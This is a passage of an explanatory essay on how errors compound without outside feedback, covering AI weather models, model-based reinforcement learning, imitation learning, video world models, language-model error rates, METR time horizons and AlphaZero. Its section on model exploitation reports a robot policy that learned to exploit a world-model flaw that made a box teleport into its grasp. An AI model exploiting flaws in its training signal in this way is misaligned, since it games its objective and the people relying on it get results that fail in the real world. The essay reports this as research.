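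Instruments measure only a small part of the atmosphere, so forecasting centres also use a pressure reading at the ground to adjust their estimate of the wind several kilometres up. Many calculate the size of that adjustment by running a set of slightly different forecasts, called an ensemble. If the forecasts with higher pressure at a station also have stronger winds above it, a pressure reading higher than forecast raises the wind estimate. The model therefore determines how each observation changes the estimates of quantities that weren't measured.

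Early AI weather models responded badly to correction from real observations. In *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (December 2024), Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues gave several models real surface-pressure readings every six hours. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, SFNO and one version of NeuralGCM became unstable within four weeks. Another version of NeuralGCM, which includes random variation, stayed stable but had larger errors than a physics-based model. Each correction added small-scale noise that the failed models could not handle. The links between pressure and other variables also weakened, until the readings gave almost no information about the rest of the atmosphere.

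Filtering out the noise stabilised GraphCast. It matched the pressure readings about as well as the physics-based model, but its errors at mid-height in the atmosphere were still nearly three times as large. External feedback can correct the measured quantities while the rest of the estimate gets worse.

Later systems did better. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* (2025) presents ClimaX-LETKF, which takes in real observations without help from a physics-based model. Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, used a physics-based model to maintain the main estimate of the atmosphere and GraphCast to run only the ensemble that determined how to spread each correction. The system ran stably through a month of real observations, including satellite data. Its errors were no higher than those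 of an entirely physics-based system, and sometimes lower, except near the top of the model. However, the system re-centred GraphCast's ensemble on the main estimate every six hours, so this was an easier test than the one in 2024.

### Is the starting state wrong, or the model?

A forecast can fail because it starts from an inaccurate estimate of the atmosphere (state error) or because the model miscalculates how the weather changes from there (model error). Vonich and Hakim tested how far ahead GraphCast could forecast if they improved only its starting state. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with what happened, calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, made those changes and repeated the process many times.

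The improved starting states cut the error after ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a subset of 61 cases that used more precise arithmetic, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, and some skill remained until day 33. The changes to the starting states were small, about the size of the usual uncertainty in estimating them. But the method uses the later weather to choose the starting state, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The experiment shows that starting states exist from which GraphCast follows the real weather for about a month.

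Vonich and Hakim suggested that the atmosphere might be predictable beyond two weeks at large scales, and that small-scale errors might affect larger scales only weakly. If so, the missing butterfly effect in AI models would be less of a defect. But the changes to the starting states might instead have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. A better picture of the atmosphere should help any good model, so they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather. Its error fell by at most 21%, on day 4, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the improved input, which may explain some of the gap, but much of the gain was evidently specific to GraphCast.

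Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, compared two ways of correcting GraphCast's forecasts from 36 starting times. Changing only the starting state reduced the error over ten days by 79%, making a small adjustment only to the model's parameters reduced it by 76%, and doing both reduced it by 80%. Because either correction worked about equally well, matching the later weather could not show whether the starting state or the model had been wrong.

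To separate the two errors, they used Pangu-Weather as a referee. The procedure repeatedly proposed a change to the starting state and a change to GraphCast's parameters:

1. If the new starting state improved the forecasts of both models, the procedure kept it.
2. If it improved only GraphCast's forecast, the procedure rejected it and changed GraphCast's parameters instead.
3. If it improved only Pangu-Weather's forecast, or neither, the procedure changed nothing.

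A real correction to the atmosphere should help both models, while a change that exploits GraphCast's faults should help only GraphCast. Without the referee, the new starting states reduced the error in the height of a mid-level pressure surface by 79% in GraphCast and 14% in Pangu-Weather. With it, the reductions were 31% and 21%, and the average gap narrowed from 64 percentage points to 10. When the changes to its parameters were included, GraphCast's error still fell by 75%.

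The separation is incomplete because comparing the two models cannot reveal a fault they share, and both learned from ERA5, which has its own errors. The changes to GraphCast's parameters also helped little without the matching starting state. Applied alone, they improved the first day's forecast by 7% but made the fifth day's 9% worse, so they may have fitted one particular stretch of weather instead of correcting a general fault.

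In another experiment, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the model separately for each day of the forecast. This cut the error by 87%, but a method this flexible can match almost any sequence of weather without being right about the cause. They now say it is unclear where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins, and are less certain that their 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer limit to predictability.

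## Agents trained inside a learned simulator

An agent that learns from a simulator chooses its actions based on the simulator's predictions, and those actions determine which situations it meets next. The simulator's errors can therefore affect what the agent learns to do, as well as adding up over a rollout.

### Learning from imagined experience

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward, a number that it receives at each step, such as 1 for reaching a goal. The total over a run is the return, and the rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. In model-based reinforcement learning the agent also learns a world model, and gets most of its practice there. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, describe how this works in DreamerV3, a leading method:

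1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what it observed, did and earned.
2. The world model trains on sequences drawn at random from this store.
3. The world model generates rollouts, and the policy trains on them. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each state, and the policy shifts towards actions with better prospects.
4. The updated policy goes back to the real environment, and the cycle repeats.

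No outside information enters during step 3. Step 4 adds new data from the states the current policy actually visits.

### Exploiting the model's mistakes

Step 3 favours any action that the model predicts will go well, even if the prediction is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation. Suppose 100 policies are equally good in reality, and the model's estimates of them have random, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 policies, the figure is about 3.9. Searching more policies with the same model therefore widens the gap between predicted and real results.

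*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot policy that was trained to pick up a box inside a world model. Training exposed a flaw in the model, which made the box teleport into the robot's grasp when the hand moved into a lifting pose. The researchers then ran the faulty policy on the real robot and used recordings of the result to correct the model. Recordings of a competent policy might never have included an empty-handed lift.

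*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a world model must rank some worse policy above a better one, unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real world does or rates them all the same. Outside those two cases, a model can't merely fail to tell some policies apart while ordering the rest correctly. The proof applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, when the policy's probabilities can vary continuously. The ranking errors occur because some policy can be adjusted slightly in a way that raises its predicted return but lowers its real return. The result also holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

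The theorem counts even the smallest reversal, so it does not show that exploitation is always serious. How serious it is depends on the size of the model's errors and how far ahead the agent plans.

### The simulation lemma

A result from 2002 by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, the simulation lemma, limits the damage. A simple version makes three assumptions:

- The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the maximum return over H steps is H.
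- The model has the right rewards and the right starting state.
- For every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most e. This means that a simulated step and a real step can be paired so that they lead to different states with probability at most e.

Now start a rollout and a real run together under the same policy. They separate with probability at most e per step, so the probability that they have separated after t steps is at most t × e. Once they separate, their rewards can differ by at most 1 per step. Adding this up over H steps, the predicted return can be wrong by at most

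e × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H−1)) = e × H × (H−1)/2

The model might overestimate the policy that scores highest in it by this amount and underestimate the best policy by the same amount. The agent can therefore lose up to twice this amount, or about e × H², by relying on the model.

With e = 0.01 and H = 10, the loss is at most 0.9, or roughly a tenth of the maximum return. With H = 100, the limit is 99 out of a possible 100, so the lemma rules out almost no loss. Lobel and Parr (2024) showed in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the original bound is much too loose at long horizons, and they proved the tightest possible one. The original is loose partly because it ignores the fact that a rollout that has already separated from reality cannot separate again. Accounting for this reduces the largest possible error for a single policy over 100 steps from 49.5 to about 37.

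*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tighter bound to calculate a safe horizon. Suppose a designer accepts some reversals, but not one where a policy earns over 1 unit more return than another in the model and over 1 unit less in the real world. With e = 0.01, the guarantee holds up to an effective horizon (roughly how far ahead rewards still count) of 11 steps. Making the model 100 times as accurate extends this only to 101 steps. If the designer instead tolerates losing a fixed share of the maximum return, the usable horizon grows roughly in proportion to accuracy, as it did for drift with L = 1.

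None of this is exponential, unlike the errors in the earlier table at L = 1.1, because e is now the probability of being wrong at all, whereas in the table it was a distance. A model that always places a ball one millimetre from its true position has a tiny error when e is a distance, but the largest possible error, e = 1, when e is a probability. Developers often train a model to predict states that are close to the real ones, which does not give them the small e that the lemma requires. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this mismatch, more than accumulation, may explain model-based learning's bad reputation for compounding errors.

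The assumption about "every state and action" is also stronger than necessary. For a given policy, the model only has to be accurate in the states that policy visits in the real world. Errors there matter only if they change the predicted future reward, as the version of the lemma in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) makes explicit, so a model can get the colour of the floor wrong without harm. But the training data came from earlier policies, which may have visited other states, so distribution shift arises here too. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second form of the lemma with an extra term for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data.

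### Short rollouts from real states

The usual way to avoid the worst case is to keep rollouts short. According to the same survey, quadratic error growth is why MBPO, an influential method from 2019, used rollouts of fewer than about ten steps. Each rollout starts from a state the agent actually visited. With e = 0.01, a five-step rollout has at most a 5% chance of separating from reality, compared with 63% for a 100-step rollout. Because the starting points come from all parts of the task, many short rollouts can together cover a long task. A learned value estimate, like the critic's, stands in for the reward that would come after each rollout ends.

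This moves some of the risk to the value estimate, which can also be too optimistic. But the rollout no longer has to be as long as the task, as it is in the worst-case calculation. Robotics researchers use the same idea. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes starting rollouts from keyframes, which are selected moments in a task, to limit how far errors build up.

### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft diamond

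*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learns in imagination, meaning inside a learned simulator. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. To get diamonds, players have to gather wood, make tools, find and smelt iron, and dig deep underground. This takes experienced humans about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

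Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. Next it learned to copy the players and to predict when they would complete subtasks such as mining iron ore. Finally, its policy was trained in rollouts from the world model, with the predicted completions as rewards. Hafner and colleagues then tested it in 1,000 one-hour games, each in a new random world. The table compares the agent before and after training in rollouts.

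| Item obtained | Before practice (% of games) | After practice (% of games) |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9 | 29.0 |
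| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Seven diamonds in 1,000 games is a low success rate. The iron pickaxe results are better evidence, because the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with no new information from the game. The average time to get the pickaxe also fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. A learner can improve for a while on what its model already contains, though the experiment does not show for how long.

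Several design choices kept errors from building up in Dreamer 4's world model, which creates each frame by removing noise in four steps. The model predicts the clean result directly. Many models of this type instead predict the direction from the noise to the finished image, which can introduce subtle errors in fine detail that accumulate from frame to frame. On a measure of how much 20-second clips differ from real footage, Dreamer 4 scored 57, while the same design with the more common prediction target scored 124 (lower is better). The model also adds a little noise to its own earlier frames before using them as input, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in them.

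Other choices made the model harder to exploit. Hafner and colleagues gave the agent extra clips of successful play while it was learning to copy players, but left these clips out of the world model's training so that the model would not predict success too readily. They also hid the current task from the part of the network that predicts the future. During imagined practice, a penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from human behaviour, and every rollout started from a recorded moment.

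The model is still far from a copy of Minecraft. Its memory covers 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change on their own. A human player attempted 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. Five worked in the best earlier model, which tended to fill the scene with large structures after the player had placed a few blocks.

Dreamer 4 received outside information in several ways. The recordings showed how the game works and how people play it, and their event labels supplied the rewards. During the test, the researchers gave the agent a fixed sequence of subtasks, and the real game sent it a new image 20 times a second. So Dreamer 4 never had to imagine 24,000 actions in a row, and errors about its current situation had little time to grow. Most of the recordings did not need to include the players' actions. Adding actions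 for all 2,541 hours improved the model's predictions of what actions would do, and adding them for only 100 hours gave 85% of that improvement on one measure of image quality and 100% on another.

### The same data without the interaction

Dreamer 4 left out step 4 of the cycle, the return to the real environment. Chen and colleagues measured what that step contributes, using DreamerV3 on 31 simulated tasks that included walking, handling objects with a robot arm and playing simple arcade games. They compared three agents:

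- The Active agent goes through the whole cycle and learns from its own experience, over a million steps.
- The Passive agent learns from everything the Active agent collected, and has access to all of it from the start.
- The Tandem agent learns from the same data in exactly the order in which the Active agent used them. It differs only in the random starting values of its networks.

The Passive and Tandem agents did worse than the Active agent on many tasks, the Tandem agent especially. All three should have done about equally well if only the data mattered. One exception was a version of Space Invaders, where the Passive agent learned faster than the Active one, probably because it had examples of good play from the beginning.

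In a simple maze, the agent had to move a ball from one corner to the opposite one, and only the Active agent succeeded. The places along its final route appeared in the data a median of 650 times, against 54.5 for the Passive agent's route and 37 for the Tandem agent's. The offline agents failed because they wandered into places with little data, where the world model predicted badly. At one point the Passive agent's model produced an image of the ball near the goal when the ball was still far away. Bad predictions led to bad actions, which often took the agents to even less familiar places. On other tasks, too, the offline agents' critics predicted high returns for runs that earned little.

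Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the Active agent's ability to correct itself. If its model wrongly predicts a reward somewhere, the policy goes there and finds none, and the model trains on that experience. The offline agents start from different random values and so make different mistakes, which the Active agent's data may not correct. When the researchers gave the Tandem agent the Active agent's world model at every stage of training, the gap almost disappeared on one hopping task but stayed large on a four-legged walking task. Errors in the policy therefore mattered as well as errors in the model.

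A small amount of fresh experience closed most of the gap. When the Passive agent collected new data equal to 10% of its training data, at regular intervals, its performance recovered to the Active agent's level. An adaptive version collected data only when the world model's error on the agent's current behaviour was more than 1.35 times its error on the stored data. It did about as well with an average of 5.67% new data, ranging from 0.5% on Space Invaders to 9.8% on a pick-and-place task.

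That 6% leaves out the real-environment steps used to decide when to collect new data. The adaptive agent ran four test episodes in the real environment every 5,000 steps. If an episode lasts 500 steps, as on the maze and one of the running tasks, the tests add up to at least 400,000 steps over a full run, several times the amount of new training data. Chen and colleagues say that testing less often would reduce this, and that a check needing no real interaction would be better.

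Passive agents also did much better, even without fresh interaction, when they learned from the data of an agent that had explored widely, because such data covered more of the places where they might go wrong. On hard tasks, pure exploration devoted too much effort to irrelevant places, and a mixture of exploring and pursuing the task could work better. Learning only from the second half of the Active agent's experience, after that agent had become competent, lowered the Passive agent's performance further. A learner may therefore not need continuing feedback if its original data already cover its likely mistakes.

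*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) provides evidence from real robots that better coverage can come from simulation. The researchers improved a video model of a robot arm with simulated examples of how different actions in the same situation turn out. They trained one policy in the original model and one in the improved model, then ran each policy 50 times in each of four real scenes, with an operator who did not know which policy was running. The success rate was 46.0% with the original model and 76.5% with the improved one. The biggest gain, from 14% to 62%, was in a scene where the robot had to complete two steps in a row. The improvement needed no new experience from the real robot, but it needed a simulator that was right about the consequences of the robot's actions.

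### Copying an expert

Errors can also compound in an agent that has no world model. In imitation learning, an agent learns a policy by copying an expert's recorded actions. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action may be worse.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that imitating an expert can make errors grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out on their own. Suppose a vehicle's sideways error halves at each step if the steering does not react to it, so the error multiplier L is 0.5. The expert always drives exactly on the line, so the recordings contain no examples of correcting an error. If the learned policy happens to steer so that it adds 0.7 times the error at each step, L becomes 1.2, and after 50 steps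 the error is about 9,100 times its original size.

In this example, the learner could avoid trouble by never reacting to the state. The proof rules that out by using a pair of systems in which copying the expert requires some reaction. Each system has its own expert, whose behaviour would destabilise the other system. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system the learner is in, so whatever it does will fail in one of the two.

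The theorem covers policies that react smoothly to the current state, with at most a simple kind of randomness. If the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in every case. A learner can exactly reproduce discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, but not a continuous action such as a steering angle. Earlier work had shown that with discrete actions the error grows at most as a power of the task's length, and sometimes not at all.

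*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, proved that two common practices in robotics prevent the exponential growth in errors. In action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. In a stable system, this gives errors time to shrink before the policy reacts again. This is an odd result for the drift argument, since the agent does better by using feedback less often. Frequent observations do harm if the policy reacts to them wrongly.

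Chunking is not enough if the system is unstable without control. Zhang and colleagues' other remedy is to add random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the data show how the expert recovers from small errors. On a simulated running robot, this worked as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly consult the expert. The learner still needs outside information about recovering from errors, but it can get all of it in advance.

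### Drift in interactive video models

By 2026 developers had built world models that generate video of a place while a user moves through it. Google DeepMind released its latest, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026). The company's page for the model, *Genie 4*, lists drift among its limitations. Visual details can change and objects may not persist, and this becomes more noticeable the longer a simulation runs. The model supports about a minute of continuous interaction.

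An invented world has no true state to compare with the video, so researchers mostly check whether the world stays consistent and responds sensibly to actions. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the smoothness of the video from the consistency of the world it shows in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*. For example, a corridor can look convincing in every frame but have a different number of doors when the user walks back.

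*LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 300 tasks lasting one to three minutes. Many tasks required returning to a place seen earlier, and models with similarly consistent appearance differed substantially in how well they preserved those places. Some models moved the camera accurately in response to the controls but got physical cause and effect wrong. An agent training in such a model could learn to exploit those errors even if the picture never deteriorated.

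A measure of visual drift can miss a brief collapse if it averages over too long a stretch of video. An earlier measure divided every video into ten equal parts, so each part of a one-minute video lasted six seconds, long enough to hide such a collapse. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) replaced these parts with three-second windows that move forward one second at a time.

*Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) reviews several remedies that developers have tried. Some systems store earlier views in a memory or build an explicit three-dimensional map, so that a place looks the same on a second visit. Others train the model on noisy or self-generated frames, so that it learns to handle its own errors. *LongForcing* (2026) takes the second approach, using a teacher model to supervise the rollouts, and shows interactive examples up to 24 hours long. The longest of these were informal stress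 tests, so they are better evidence that a model can keep producing video than that it can accurately reproduce a place it showed a day earlier.

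## Language models working through long tasks

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, adds it to that text and repeats. A long answer is therefore a rollout, and a wrong token becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

### LeCun's error argument

In a debate at New York University in March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that this way of writing dooms such models. Let e be the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

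(1 − e)^n

In posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun added that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem.

Here e is a probability, as in the simulation lemma, and not a distance. The formula works equally well for the steps of a task:

| Error chance per step | Flawless after 100 steps | Flawless after 1,000 steps | Flawless after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
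| 0.01 | 37% | 0.0043% | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The chance of a flawless run falls exponentially with the number of steps, n, but the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to n. If e is the error rate per step, half of all runs are still flawless after about 0.69/e steps, so a model with a tenth of the error rate can work ten times as long. Drift at L = 1 behaved the same way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the optimistic side. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks small on a short test, but it lets a model finish tasks ten times as long.

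The formula assumes that errors are independent, that e is the same at every step, and that the model never recovers from an error. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems, especially those with a verifier, meet these conditions.

If a system with an error rate of e = 0.01 per step immediately catches and repairs 90% of its errors, its net error rate falls to 0.001, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 0.0043% to 37%. That chance still declines exponentially as tasks get longer, but ten times more slowly. The decline stops being exponential if errors can also be repaired later. For example, if a system with e = 0.01 has a chance r = 0.1 of finding and fixing an existing error at each step, its probability of being in a correct state levels off at r/(r + e), or 91%, however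 long the task lasts. This corresponds to an error multiplier below 1.

Some errors are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps and one error in a hundred is permanent, permanent errors alone reduce the chance of success to 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. On very long tasks, the rate of permanent errors may matter more than the overall error rate.

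The formula's assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Suppose a model makes no errors on half its tasks and errs at 2% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it still completes half of all 1,000-step tasks. Clustered errors can therefore make the formula far too pessimistic, or too optimistic if one error makes the next more likely.

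### Errors that provoke more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted an update as correct if the model added the right number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

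All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer, but the accuracy of individual updates fell as the runs went on.

The models might have become less accurate because the text had grown too long, or because earlier mistakes had caused more mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters almost overcame the effect of length, but not the effect of errors.

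Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It likely happens because developers train language models to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with another mistake. In navigation, drift became exponential only where an error increased its own rate of growth. Similarly, an error in the running total persists, as at L = 1, and also raises e for later steps. The growth is limited because e cannot exceed 1.

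The same researchers looked for this pattern in annotated failures from three more realistic tests of AI agents. They estimated that 20% of the failures in one test, 33% in another and 48% in the third resembled it, though they had to judge each case by hand.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Versions trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The training may have taught them to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped by making the models work on each turn afresh. Models without such reasoning also did better when the researchers kept only the most recent turns. This is possible in this task because each step needs only the latest total.

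In another experiment, the models received all the words at once and had to give the final sum. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers. With written reasoning, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. The model received no outside signal while it worked.

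### Self-correction without outside information

Asking a model to review a finished answer has been less successful. In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that without outside feedback, language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning and often made their answers worse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews this and later work. Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, stops helping after a few rounds. Models also often fail to fix an error even when told where it is, so outside information does not always help.

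A review can lower the score even if it corrects some mistakes. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the review repairs 5 of the 20 wrong ones but spoils 8 of the 80 right ones. The score falls to 77. To raise the score at 80% accuracy, a review has to repair wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95% accuracy, the rate has to be more than 19 times as high, so a better model needs a much more discriminating reviewer. A correct software test never rejects a working program, so it spoils no right answers, although it may let some faulty programs through.

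Sinha and colleagues also tested self-review in the running-total task by telling models to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models using written reasoning did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

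Those models had the dictionary and every word in front of them, so they had all the information they needed. Their checking was unreliable for the same reason as their adding. A short program would have done the sums correctly, although a model still has to call such a tool properly. Other errors come from missing information. If a model has a wrong date in its parameters, rereading its answer won't reveal the error, but looking up the date might.

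### Task length in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long a human expert needs. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish much faster than people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years.

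The horizon has since grown faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If the number of steps grows in proportion to human working time, LeCun's formula would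 require the error rate per step, e, to fall about tenfold a year.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

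Results from everyday work are lower. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the company's estimates for tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand to agents. Between March and October, success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over that period, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise.

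*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. Naam puts this at 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough because the benchmark figure was not measured directly and some of the delegated tasks in the internal data may have been impossible.

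In OpenAI's figures, success also fell less on longer tasks than LeCun's formula predicts. With a constant error rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the 23% in March should have fallen to 5% on the longer tasks, and the 46% in October to 21%. The reported figures were 13% and 35%. Researchers may have delegated only the easier long tasks, but METR found a similar departure from the formula on a fixed set of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, the agent would succeed in six out of six attempts on fewer than 2% of tasks. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks that are beyond the agent, rather than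 from chance errors accumulating over many steps.

### Feedback from running code

Most of METR's tasks in that set come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent works in a computer environment with tools, usually over many steps. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. The agent can use error messages as external feedback while it works, but the automatic score comes at the end, too late to help it.

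METR does not report how much of the agents' success depends on such feedback. Feedback is widely available in its tasks, but METR notes that agents often write code in one go where a person would use trial and error. A direct test would give the same agents the same tasks without letting them run anything.

More internal computation also helps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 and similar models had a 50% chance of answering questions that take people about three minutes, and that horizon has doubled only about once a year. The benchmarks differ from METR's tasks, so the gap between these minutes and METR's hours only roughly measures how much written reasoning helps. GPT-5 got through 2,176 additions using only written reasoning, which adds no information from outside.

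Progress is slower where nothing can check the work automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from the November update that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier found that agents' results drop substantially when someone assesses the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

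These results refute LeCun's conclusion that models which write token by token are doomed on long tasks. They are weaker evidence against the claim that learners need outside correction. In the addition task, GPT-5 had the exact rules and all the data from the start, so it only had to avoid slips. Programmers often need facts that are not in the instructions, such as how unfamiliar software behaves, and they get them by running the code. Reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers has also driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, so a low error rate during a task partly reflects feedback that the model received in training. The weaker results on judgment fit this explanation, although such tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

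## Games and mathematics, where a program can check the result

In chess, Go and formal mathematics, a program can determine exactly who has won a game or whether a proof is valid, and it can run on the same computer as the learner. AI systems have improved greatly in these fields without new observations of the physical world. These fields are therefore the strongest apparent counterexamples to the claim in *Recursive Superintelligence (Singularity) is Constrained by Drift* that all intelligence relies on feedback from its environment.

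### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). The program started with the rules of a game and a neural network with random parameters, and it never saw a human game. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and a value v between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). Training repeats four steps:

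1. Before each move, the program searches ahead with 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a promising line of play, using the exact rules to work out every new position, until it reaches one it has not examined before. The network then evaluates that position. Moves that lead to good positions get more simulations.
2. The program chooses a move, favouring those with the most simulations. It plays both sides this way until the game ends.
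3. The rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its value for each position moves towards the final result, and its move probabilities move towards the ones the search produced.

Apart from a small term that discourages large parameters, step 4 reduces this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

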